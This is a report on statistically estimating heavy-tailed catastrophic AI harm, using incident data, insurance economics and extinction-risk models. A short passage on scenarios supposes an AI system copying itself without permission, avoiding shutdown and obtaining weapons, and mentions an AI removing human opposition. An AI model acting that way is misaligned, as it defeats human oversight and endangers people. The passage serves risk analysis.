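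Estimates of catastrophic AI risk face related problems, because AI systems change too quickly to build up a record of past events comparable to those for wars, pandemics and cyber attacks. Within one family of models, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast was too low by a factor of 5 for one model size and 246 for another. A tail fitted to incidents from several generations of AI would combine data from systems that may differ at least as much as those two sizes.

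Incidents that share a cause provide less information about the tail than the same number of independent incidents. If 20 serious incidents came from only five underlying flaws, the Hill estimate rests on closer to five independent observations than 20. An estimate of 1.0 would then have an interval of about 0.1 to 1.9. Copies of one model share their flaws, so incidents involving AI are likely to cluster in this way.

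Attackers break the assumption that inputs arrive at random. A prompt that would turn up by chance once in a billion queries can become common within a day if someone finds it and posts it online. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model, and they left changes in the mix of queries for later work. Even a small change can matter, since Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores.

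A catastrophe might also come from a mechanism with no precedent, like nuclear weapons in the history of explosives. This is the missing-input problem again, but here there is no larger sample that could reveal the gap. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes taking a distribution from a similar non-AI process and adding a small probability of an extreme failure with a generalised Pareto tail. Until there are data on AI failures, experts would choose both that probability and ξ. In the earlier example of a billion-dollar loss, choosing a ξ of 1 instead of 0.5 would raise the probability of that loss from 1 in 51,000 to 1 in 2,000.

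## How heavy is the tail of harm from AI?

Researchers cannot yet estimate how heavy this tail is from the available data. They have records of many thousands of AI incidents, but few of the incidents involved large losses, and most of the records give neither a death toll nor a cost. Analysts therefore borrow tail shapes from better-documented hazards. Published tail indices for data breaches, wars and pandemics mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.7, which is low enough to imply an infinite mean. However, other researchers find that lognormal curves fit some of these hazards at least as well. The mechanisms that give these hazards heavy tails also may not operate in AI.

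### Incident databases, lawsuits and insurance claims

Public databases of AI incidents differ in what they count. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, while the OECD's monitor separates actual harms from events that could plausibly have led to harm. A third, AIAAIC, covers only events that become public, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025).

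Journalists are more likely to report a death than a wrong refund, which makes large harms look too common in the databases. But some large losses never reach the databases. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, point out that companies settle many lawsuits out of court and that other cases take years to resolve. An AI agent may also keep producing plausible but wrong output without anyone noticing. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024, but these counts don't measure the size of the lawsuits.

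The MIT AI Incident Tracker comes closer to measuring severity, because it rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the 1,498 incidents in the tracker's June 2026 edition. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents scored 1 and only 10 scored 5.

These ratings are ordered labels, so they do not determine a tail index. At most 332 incidents had a financial rating of 2 or more. If each step up the scale means three times the loss, the drop from 332 incidents to 10 over three steps implies an α of about 1.1. With tenfold steps α is 0.5, and with hundredfold steps it is 0.25. Giudici and colleagues assign no amounts to the ratings. They measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the ratings, which is different from tail weight. Environmental harm scores highest on their measure,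 although its direct ratings cluster at the bottom of the scale.

Severe cases are also scarce. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of autonomous vehicle incidents were rated negligible or minor, and only three reached "Substantial". With three events, the standard error of a Hill estimate is 58% of the estimate.

Insurance claims would be better evidence, because each one states an amount of money. However, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that no claim histories for AI agents exist yet. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, so insurers have little reason to record which claims involved AI.

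### Two distributions fitted in 2026

Two recent papers fitted distributions to quantities related to AI harm. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to group 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. About 30% of the incidents had a single report and 3.5% had more than 20. The number of reports per incident had an approximate power-law tail with an exponent of 2.53. The paper does not specify whether this exponent describes the density, which would make α 1.53 and the variance infinite, or the survival function, which would make α 2.53 and the variance finite.

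Neither value is a tail index for harm, because press coverage depends on who was involved and where, as well as on the damage. The method may also have cut off the tail, because the software compared each report with only the 150 most similar ones in each of two searches, and the largest incident had 151 reports.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, measured how severe language models' errors are. Each of 21 models answered 10,000 questions. Other AI models scored the answers in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication), and human raters checked a sample. A stretched exponential, which has the same form as a Weibull tail, fitted best for 13 models, a power law with a cut-off for four, and an exponential for the other four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal fitted best for any model. The scale stops at 4, so these results cannot show how a tail behaves in the limit.

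Wang's scores can't be converted into a tail index for harm without knowing how much more harm each extra point represents. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B made errors equally often, on 59% of questions. Among their worse errors, the number above a given score fell by a factor of 4.5 per point for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. If each extra point means ten times the harm, the tail indices are 0.66 and 1.12, so only DeepSeek's harm has an infinite mean. If each extra point means a hundred times the harm, both indices halve and both means are infinite.

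Wang also tried to forecast severe errors on hard questions from errors on easy ones. The forecast was too low by more than a factor of 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models, and it was not too high by that much for any of them. The slope of the tail was about the same for easy and hard questions, but models made more errors at every level of severity on hard questions. Forecasts based on incident records could be too low for the same reason if people have so far given AI mostly easy or low-stakes work.

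### Borrowing a tail from another hazard

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes calibration from similar events, such as cloud outages and faulty software updates, as the only way to estimate AI catastrophe losses at present. Perrier's "lookalike" proposal turns this idea into a formula:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) · F_ordinary(t) + ε · F_extreme(t)

Here each F is a cumulative distribution function. F_ordinary comes from the comparable process, adjusted if AI is expected to be faster or more accurate. F_extreme is the generalised Pareto distribution for rare failures, which occur with probability ε.

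Perrier illustrates the method with an invented warehouse. People take an average of 10 time units to pick an order. Robots usually take 8, but 2% of the time they malfunction, with a Pareto-distributed delay. AI changes demand forecasting and delivery in a similar way. In one simulation, using AI at all three stages cut the chance of a total above 30 from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In another simulation, where each stage could move between working and failing, AI made both the average and the tail worse. These results illustrate the assumptions and are not evidence about real warehouses.

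The ordinary part of the formula is easy to check, because a busy warehouse would soon have enough orders to measure whether robots average 8 units. The extreme part takes much longer. As the previous section showed, when the estimated α is 1.5, it takes about 35 extreme events for the 95% interval to exclude an infinite mean. Observing that many would take about 1,750 orders if ε is 2%, but 35 million if ε is one in a million, and the company will probably have replaced the AI system before it fills 35 million orders.

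Perrier relies on experts to choose ε and ξ, but also suggests asking a language model for plausible outcomes and fitting the distribution to its answers. Those answers would reflect what people have written about such systems, so they cannot independently test the assumed tail. Expert judgment has sometimes worked with little data. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear insurers who estimated one serious accident per 400 reactor-years. Later experience showed this to be about right, whereas a government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000. But the insurers were estimating how often accidents happen, which corresponds to ε, so their success is little evidence that experts can choose ξ.

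The same gap appears in expert surveys about AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe various harms would be by late 2030. The most severe category covered events such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts put the chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause harm this severe at 21.5% on average. The paper presents such numbers as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

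The top category has no upper limit, so the answers give no information about the shape of the tail within it. If an event kills more than a million people and the tail follows a power law above that point, the chance that it kills more than 100 million is 10% with an α of 0.5, 1% with an α of 1 and 0.1% with an α of 1.5.

### Data breaches, wars and pandemics

Data breaches are probably the closest well-studied hazard to ordinary AI failures. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found that the number of personal records lost per breach had a power-law tail with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. With an index this low, ten times as many breaches typically lose about 27 times as many records in total. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) instead fitted a lognormal to a public collection of breaches.

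The disagreement matters most for the largest breaches. Between 100,000 and a million records, the survival function of a lognormal with a median of 2,000 records and a σ of 3 falls by the same factor as that of a power law with α = 0.7. Above a million records, the lognormal's survival function falls faster. The next table gives the share of breaches over a million records that exceed larger sizes.

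| Size of breach | Power law, α = 0.7 | Lognormal, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million records | 20% | 12% |
| Over 100 million records | 4% | 0.8% |
| Over 1 billion records | 0.8% | 0.03% |

Maillart and Sornette attribute their index to the sizes of organisations, which follow a power law with an α of about 1. The largest possible breach at an organisation grows with its size to the power 1.3, so breaches have an α of about 1/1.3, or 0.77. This is a reason to use the same index for an AI agent that leaks the customer records of the organisation using it. The reasoning does not apply to a flaw in a model that thousands of organisations use at once, because the damage then depends on how widely the model has spread.

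Estimates of the tail index for wars are even lower. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) found an index of about 0.53 for battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2016) found an index between 0.4 and 0.7 for conflicts over about 2,000 years. Neither study found statistically clear evidence that large wars have become rarer since 1945. Wars grow when opponents escalate by mobilising more people and weapons. Harm from an AI-assisted war might grow the same way, but harm from a faulty medical chatbot would not.

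For pandemics, Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, estimated ξ at about 1.6, or α at about 0.6, from the roughly 25 epidemics in their data with more than 200,000 deaths. With so few events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.5, so a 95% interval for α runs from about 0.4 to 1.7 and includes tails with a finite mean. Corral (2021), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, found that a lognormal could explain the same data equally well. The analogy with AI is strongest for things that copy themselves, such as malicious software that spreads between AI agents. An AI-designed virus could cause an actual pandemic, but past epidemics would provide little evidence about how deadly it might be.

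### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Trout and colleagues argue that AI is becoming safer per use while its worst failures become more damaging. Their index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over two years. They caution that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of events.

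Trout and colleagues cite a series of cases as evidence for larger losses. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature, alleging that they had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect some current wrongful-death suits to settle for millions or tens of millions. They also cite the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos-class models as a sign that much larger losses are possible.

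The largest loss on record can rise without the tail getting heavier, because more incidents mean more chances of an extreme one. If the number of incidents doubles each year, it quadruples in two years. Under an unchanged power law, the largest loss is then typically 2.5 times as large with an α of 1.5 and 16 times as large with an α of 0.5. Edwards and colleagues similarly found that, despite alarming headlines, data breaches had not increased in size or frequency, and that a heavy tail was enough to explain the record cases. A separate reason to expect the tail of AI harm to change is that companies are giving agents more power to move money and alter software.

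Heavy tails also undermine diversification, which normally lets an insurer predict its average claim more accurately by selling more policies. If claims are independent and have finite variance, four times as many policies halve the typical error in the average. With an α of 1.5, halving it takes eight times as many. With an α of 0.7, the average doesn't converge and typically becomes 2.7 times as large whenever the number of policies grows tenfold, so total claims typically grow faster than premiums.

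Shared failures cause a similar problem even when the tail is light. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business AI deployments, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of policyholders. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the risk that remains. Let q be the chance of a shared failure, A the average claim if it happens and B the average claim otherwise. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

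q(1 − q)(A − B)²

Suppose q is 1%, A is $100,000 and B is $1,000. The average claim per policy has an expected value of about $2,000, but its standard deviation stays near $9,850 however many policies the insurer sells.

Insurers can limit their own losses by capping payouts or excluding failures of the underlying model, which leaves customers and the public to bear the rest of the harm. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that, where governments would have to step in.

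### The upper limit on harm

No event can kill more people than are alive, so the distribution of deaths must have a finite mean even if a power law with an α below 1 fits the data well. Simply cutting the power law off at the world's population would pile up probability at the limit or require an arbitrary correction. Cirillo and Taleb instead stretch the bounded data onto an unbounded scale. If Y is the number of deaths, L the smallest number they include and H the upper limit, the stretched value is

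Z = L − H · ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

With an H of 8 billion, the stretching barely affects events of the size found in historical records, so a toll of 100 million becomes 100.6 million. Larger tolls change more. Four billion becomes 5.5 billion, and Z grows without limit as Y approaches H. Because Z is unbounded, the analyst can fit a power-law tail to it and then convert the resulting probabilities back into deaths.

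If Z follows a power law with α = 0.5 for events that kill more than a million people, the median event kills 4 million, but the mean is about 158 million. Lowering H to 2 billion would halve the mean, so the mean depends heavily on a limit that no recorded event has approached. If α is 1.5, the mean is just under 3 million with either limit. For wars, Cirillo and Taleb found that the mean calculated this way was roughly three times the average in the historical record.

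Financial harm also has a limit, but a less definite one. Damage to property cannot exceed the value of all property, but lost future income can add much more to the total. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if businesses stopped adopting AI and insurers withdrew cover.

### Extinction as a separate outcome

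Cirillo and Taleb's transformation assigns zero probability to everyone dying, because Z would have to be infinite, but a positive probability to almost everyone dying. In the example with α = 0.5, 1.3% of events that kill more than a million people would kill over half of humanity, and 0.5% would kill over 99%.

Suppose an expert gives AI a 10% chance of causing an event with more than a million deaths. Extending the tail with an α of 0.5 gives a 0.05% chance of more than 99% of humanity dying. With an α of 1, the chance is 0.0003%, almost 200 times lower. Both figures come from extending a curve, so they don't show whether AI could kill that many people, or how.

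The mechanism could make extinction more or less likely than the curve implies. Wars tend to end when one side gives in, and epidemics slow as fewer people are left to infect, but an AI system deliberately trying to remove human opposition might have no reason to stop halfway. On the other hand, killing the last isolated groups could be much harder than killing most people, and survivors would have time to react.

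A clearer model therefore gives extinction its own probability, p. For any number of deaths y below the whole population,

Pr(deaths > y) = (1 − p) · S(y) + p

where S(y) is the tail for events that leave survivors. As y approaches the world's population, S(y) falls to zero and p remains. Better data on ordinary incidents would improve the estimate of S without necessarily changing p. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. People can dispute that figure, but they would have to do so by arguing about AI systems' abilities, goals and safeguards.

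In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to organise such arguments. They point out that a loss distribution is meaningless until someone can describe the losses, and that many possible AI catastrophes have neither happened nor been imagined. In their scheme, one team writes detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates their probability and cost. The US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

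Scenarios also show which smaller incidents are relevant to extinction. If a scenario requires an AI system to copy itself without permission, avoid shutdown and obtain weapons, then an agent that copies itself without permission is evidence about the first step, even if it does no damage. Incidents in which a chatbot costs an airline a refund are not evidence about any of these steps, however many occur.

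## When does the tail decide an expected-loss calculation?

An expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Governments use expected losses to decide how much to spend on preventing disasters. Extreme outcomes can make up nearly all of the sum or hardly any of it, and a heavy tail does not by itself determine which.

Suppose a certain kind of AI incident always kills at least 1,000 people, and the death toll follows a power law above that level. Any toll above 8.3 billion, the world's population, counts as 8.3 billion. If m is the minimum and H is the cap, the expected number of deaths per incident is

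m + ∫ (m/x)^α dx, with x running from m to H

For α = 1, the integral is m · ln(H/m). For other values, it is m · ((H/m)^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α).

| Tail index | Expected deaths per incident | Share from incidents that kill over a million | Expected deaths if the worst 1 in 1,000 incidents are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 3,000 | 3% | 2,700 |
| α = 1 | 17,000 | 59% | 6,900 |
| α = 0.7 | 394,000 | 96% | 43,000 |

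The bottom row is the closest to published estimates for wars, pandemics and data breaches.

Including a separate one-in-100,000 chance that an incident kills everyone adds 83,000 expected deaths. With α = 1.5, the total rises from 3,000 to 86,000, and with α = 1 it rises from 17,000 to 100,000, so extinction accounts for most of both totals. With α = 0.7, the total rises from 394,000 to 477,000, and the power law still accounts for more than four-fifths of it.

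The α = 0.7 case already includes some extinction risk. Its capped power law gives a 1.4 in 100,000 chance of reaching 8.3 billion deaths, which accounts for 119,000 of the 394,000 expected deaths. An analyst who adds a separate extinction probability to this tail may be counting the same risk twice.

### Comparing probability with damage

The rows differ because probability falls at different rates as losses grow. If we divide the losses into bands, each ten times as large as the one before, then from one band to the next the loss rises by a factor of 10 and the probability falls by a factor of 10^α. The contribution to the expected loss therefore changes by a factor of 10^(1−α), which is about 0.3 for α = 1.5, exactly 1 for α = 1 and about 2 for α = 0.7.

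Smaller incidents contribute most of the expected loss if α is above 1, but the largest possible incidents contribute most of it if α is below 1. This is why the upper limit on deaths matters so much for the heaviest tails.

Society may also regard one disaster with a million deaths as worse than a thousand disasters with a thousand deaths each. If harm grows as x^b, where x is the number of deaths, each tenfold band of deaths contributes 10^(b−α) times as much expected harm as the band below it. The tail dominates the expected harm once α falls to b or below. With b = 1.5, even the tail with α = 1.5 contributes equally in every band.

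Including a separate probability p of extinction per incident adds p times the world's population to expected deaths. If p is 1%, this term is 83 million deaths, over 200 times the contribution of the heaviest tail in the table, so the choice of α barely changes the total. If p is one in a million, the term is 8,300 deaths, and the total depends mainly on α.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) suggests testing how much the tail matters by repeating a calculation with rarer and rarer events included. For example, planners deciding how far from a fault to allow building might first consider only earthquakes that happen at least once a century. They could then add once-in-a-thousand-year earthquakes, then once-in-ten-thousand-year ones. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the tail matters little. Nordhaus calls it weak tail dominance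 if the distance settles slowly and strong tail dominance if it never settles. In the earlier example, the cap makes every row settle eventually. Without the cap, the rows with α = 1 and α = 0.7 would never settle.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument for strong tail dominance comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman proved that expected loss can be infinite even when the underlying risk has a light tail. He called this the dismal theorem. The argument has five steps.

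**1. Extra consumption matters more to poorer people.** Let C be future consumption per person after climate damage, with today's level equal to 1. Weitzman starts with a standard utility function, which measures how well off people are:

U(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, is constant at every level of consumption. Marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, is C^(−γ). With γ = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them.

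**2. Expected marginal utility determines how much people would give up for safety.** Let Y = ln C, so a very negative Y means ruin. Ignoring the discount for impatience, people would give up E[C^(−γ)] = E[e^(−γY)] units today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future.

**3. If the spread is known, the price is finite.** Suppose Y is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then

E[e^(−γY)] = exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

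With γ = 2 and μ = 0, this is 7.4 for s = 1, about 3,000 for s = 2 and 66 million for s = 3.

**4. If the spread is unknown, the forecast has a power-law tail.** People must estimate s from n past observations. Weitzman starts with a prior distribution for s proportional to s^(−k), a form that favours no particular scale of measurement. After the n observations, the probability density of a very large s falls like s^(−(n+k)). Averaging the normal curves over all values of s gives a Student-t distribution:

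f(y) ∝ (1 + (y − μ)²/(nv))^(−(n+k)/2)

Here v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. The curve looks nearly normal in the middle, but its tails are power laws. An unknown hazard rate turned an exponential waiting time into a power law in the same way.

**5. Marginal utility grows faster than the probability shrinks.** When Y = −z for a large z, the density is proportional to z^(−(n+k)), while marginal utility is e^(γz). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so average marginal utility is infinite. More observations make the density fall faster, but no finite number of them makes the average finite.

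Weitzman's proof also works if the normal distribution in the third step is replaced by one with a limited range, such as the uniform, because the limit is unknown when the scale is unknown.

### What makes the average infinite

The theorem holds only if consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero and marginal utility rises without limit as it does. The unknown spread gives near-zero consumption a tiny probability, and the unlimited marginal utility makes the price infinite despite that tiny probability.

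The infinity comes from values of z above (n + k)/γ, where the product z^(−(n+k)) · e^(γz) stops shrinking and starts growing. With γ = 2 and n + k = 10, this turning point is z = 5, where consumption is a little under 1% of today's. With n + k = 50, it is z = 25, where consumption is one 72-billionth of today's. Nobody could survive on that, so for a well-studied risk the infinity comes from outcomes that mean nothing in practice. For a poorly studied risk, the product starts growing at about the consumption level of a collapsed civilisation.

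Weitzman puts climate change in the poorly studied group and large asteroid collisions in the well-studied group, because astronomers know a lot about orbits and past impacts. He also lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes that might deserve their own calculation, though he considers climate change more worrying.

### Does the theorem apply to real risks?

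In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions rarely hold. His later paper gives a simpler version in which 1/C, the reciprocal of consumption, has a power-law tail. If the tail's index is α, the chance that consumption falls below c is proportional to c^α. Expected marginal utility is finite whenever α exceeds γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, so it stays finite even with a heavy tail if risk aversion is low enough.

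Nordhaus estimated α from ten-year changes in output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The estimate was 4.2 for declines of more than about 15%, and 2.4, give or take 0.75, for declines of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was too light for the theorem to apply. With γ = 2, both estimates give a finite answer, but the second is too close to 2 to rule out an infinite one. It also depends heavily on Liberia, which had the most extreme observations.

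Weitzman's version makes the much stronger assumption that the logarithm of consumption has the power-law tail. Expected marginal utility is then infinite for every positive γ, however large the tail index. National output data cannot test this assumption for a worldwide catastrophe, because countries in crisis have so far had functioning neighbours.

Nordhaus also objects that scientists have more information than a sample of past observations. Ice-core records, for example, suggest that a doubling of carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet by more than about 12°C. A firm upper limit on the uncertain quantity removes the infinity. Weitzman answers that limiting the warming does not limit the harm. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he points out that the standard damage formula gives a loss of 19% of world output for 10°C of warming. Economists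 calibrated that formula to small temperature changes, and nobody knows how much damage 10°C would do.

### Limiting marginal utility

Nordhaus's objection to Weitzman's utility function is more damaging. Suppose the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's function, people should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^20, because the function treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. But real societies tolerate tiny risks of total ruin when removing them is very expensive.

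Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, likewise argues that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. If marginal utility has a limit, its expected value is finite for any distribution. A light-tailed distribution can even give a higher willingness to pay than a heavy-tailed one.

Weitzman's own figures show how this can happen. He compares a Pareto and a normal distribution for the warming caused by doubling greenhouse gas concentrations. Both give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. He then calculates the chances of extreme warming at various concentrations, in parts per million (ppm).

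| | Pareto | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5°C at 600 ppm | 15% | 14% |
| Over 10°C at 600 ppm | 1.9% | 0.001% |
| Over 5°C at 800 ppm | 38% | 42% |
| Over 10°C at 800 ppm | 4.8% | 0.64% |

At 800 ppm, the normal distribution gives a higher chance of passing 5°C than the heavy-tailed distribution does, but a lower chance of passing 10°C. If damage stopped growing at 5°C, the normal distribution would therefore imply the larger expected loss. The heavy-tailed distribution implies the larger loss only if warming above 10°C is at least twice as bad as warming between 5°C and 10°C.

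Weitzman accepts that willingness to pay cannot really be infinite and calls infinity "a side show". In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he argues that any limit replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the economist sets the limit. For instance, replacing marginal utility C^(−γ) with (C + c₀)^(−γ) keeps it finite when consumption C is zero. With γ = 2, the maximum marginal utility is about 10,000 times today's level if c₀ is 0.01, and about a million times if c₀ is 0.001. The two functions are almost identical at ordinary levels of consumption, so everyday behaviour provides little evidence about which is right.

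This reply works when a sizeable part of the probability lies near the limit, but fails when nearly all of it lies in the range where economists agree about utility. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2012) fitted light-tailed gamma distributions to warming and its economic effects. He found that willingness to pay to limit warming was generally below 2% of consumption, unless he assumed extreme parameter values or a large shift in the temperature distribution.

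### Putting a finite value on civilisation

Weitzman's 2009 paper keeps the expected loss finite by setting a lowest survivable level of consumption, D. He ties D to the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much people pay to reduce small risks of death. If λ is that value as a multiple of yearly consumption and γ = 2, then D = 1/(1 + λ). λ is roughly 100 for an individual. Weitzman thinks it should be much higher for civilisation as a whole, but he cannot say how much higher.

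Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With λ = 1,000, society should give up as much as 83% of its consumption to prevent it. The same formula gives 33% with λ = 100 and 98% with λ = 10,000. These large percentages come from the value of survival, and they would be the same under any tail because the catastrophe's probability and size are fixed.

The tail matters again when it determines the probability of catastrophe. In his 2011 paper, Weitzman supposes that warming of more than 10°C would kill everyone, and he values a life at $10 million, or about 200 years of average American income. He uses a Pareto and a normal distribution that pass through the same two points. At 800 ppm, the Pareto makes it worth paying about ten years' income per person to avoid the catastrophe, compared with 1.3 years' for the normal. At 600 ppm, the figures are nearly four years'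 income and less than a day's, so the choice of distribution determines whether prevention is a priority or almost worthless.

### Infinite losses cannot rank policies

Nordhaus also objects that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If the expected loss is infinite both with and without a carbon tax, we can't decide whether to adopt the tax by comparing the two infinities. A decision depends on how much a policy changes the loss. The worst asteroids might dominate the total expected loss from asteroids, but if no policy could stop them, they should not influence policy.

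Weitzman concedes that he does not know how much extra caution his theorem justifies, but he maintains that it justifies some. In his view, someone who thinks a heavy tail and a light tail are equally plausible should lean towards the policy suited to the heavy tail, because a mistake does far more harm if the tail is heavy. Similarly, a homeowner who hears equally credible advice for and against buying fire insurance should lean towards buying it.

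The comparison works if the insurance carries no catastrophic risk. Weitzman acknowledges that nuclear power, geoengineering and burying carbon dioxide all have bad tails, which an economist would have to weigh against that of climate change. Another objection to his theorem is that society can wait, learn and correct its course. He rejects this for climate change because about a third of any added carbon dioxide is still in the air a century later. The argument is therefore strongest when the harm is irreversible and the remedy has limited downsides.

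### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Economists who study AI catastrophe have mostly used a stated probability of extinction instead of a tail. In the leading example, *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) weighs the risk against the prospect of much faster economic growth. Markus' Academy's (2023) summary of his lecture on the paper describes two models in which a planner decides whether to use AI.

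In the simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction in each year of use. The planner chooses how long to run it before switching it off for good. If g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and u(c) is the utility of being alive with consumption c, another year is worthwhile as long as

u(c) / (c · u′(c)) < g/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, while the right-hand side is 10. How soon the left-hand side reaches 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, where γ = 1 means logarithmic utility.

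| Curvature | Consumption when AI is switched off | Years of use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.6 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so the planner keeps accepting extinction risk for decades. With γ = 2, people soon have most of the wellbeing that consumption can provide and have more to lose by dying. On this calibration, even unlimited consumption would raise utility by a sixth, from 6 to 7, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in consumption could justify almost any risk. This result depends on unlimited gains at high consumption, whereas Weitzman's infinity came from unlimited losses near zero consumption.

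The stated risk, δ, matters as much as the curvature of the utility function. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5, and a planner with logarithmic utility never switches AI on. If δ is 0.5%, the same planner runs it for 140 years and accepts a 50% risk of extinction.

Jones also finds that if AI helped people live longer, fairly large risks could be worth taking even when γ is above 1, because extra years of life don't bring diminishing returns the way extra consumption within a year does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining lifespan and left consumption unchanged, a person who valued all years equally would accept a one-off risk of up to 50%.

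These results depend on what the planner would have without AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds economic growth from other sources and the option of pausing AI to work on safety. Both additions weaken the case for accepting high risks. For example, someone with logarithmic utility would accept a one-off 40% risk for a 55-fold rise in consumption if the alternative were no growth, but only a 26% risk if consumption would have quadrupled anyway. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible, while Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) suggest that faster growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

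### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop AI regardless and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

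In his model, the risk of extinction after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share that spending could remove, and *a* measures how effective the spending is. Jones's baseline is a one-off risk of 1% that arrives after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He sets γ to 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

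The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
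| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present-day population | 29.5% |

The curvature parameter γ matters much less here than in *The AI Dilemma*. With the value of life held at $10 million, changing γ from 2 to 1 raises optimal spending to about 18%, and changing γ to 3 lowers it to about 14%. Jones takes the value of survival directly from policy practice, so γ affects only how painful it is to give up consumption today.

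The best amount to spend falls to zero if the initial risk is below about 0.24% and the other baseline values are unchanged. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with each uncertain input drawn from a range, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs.

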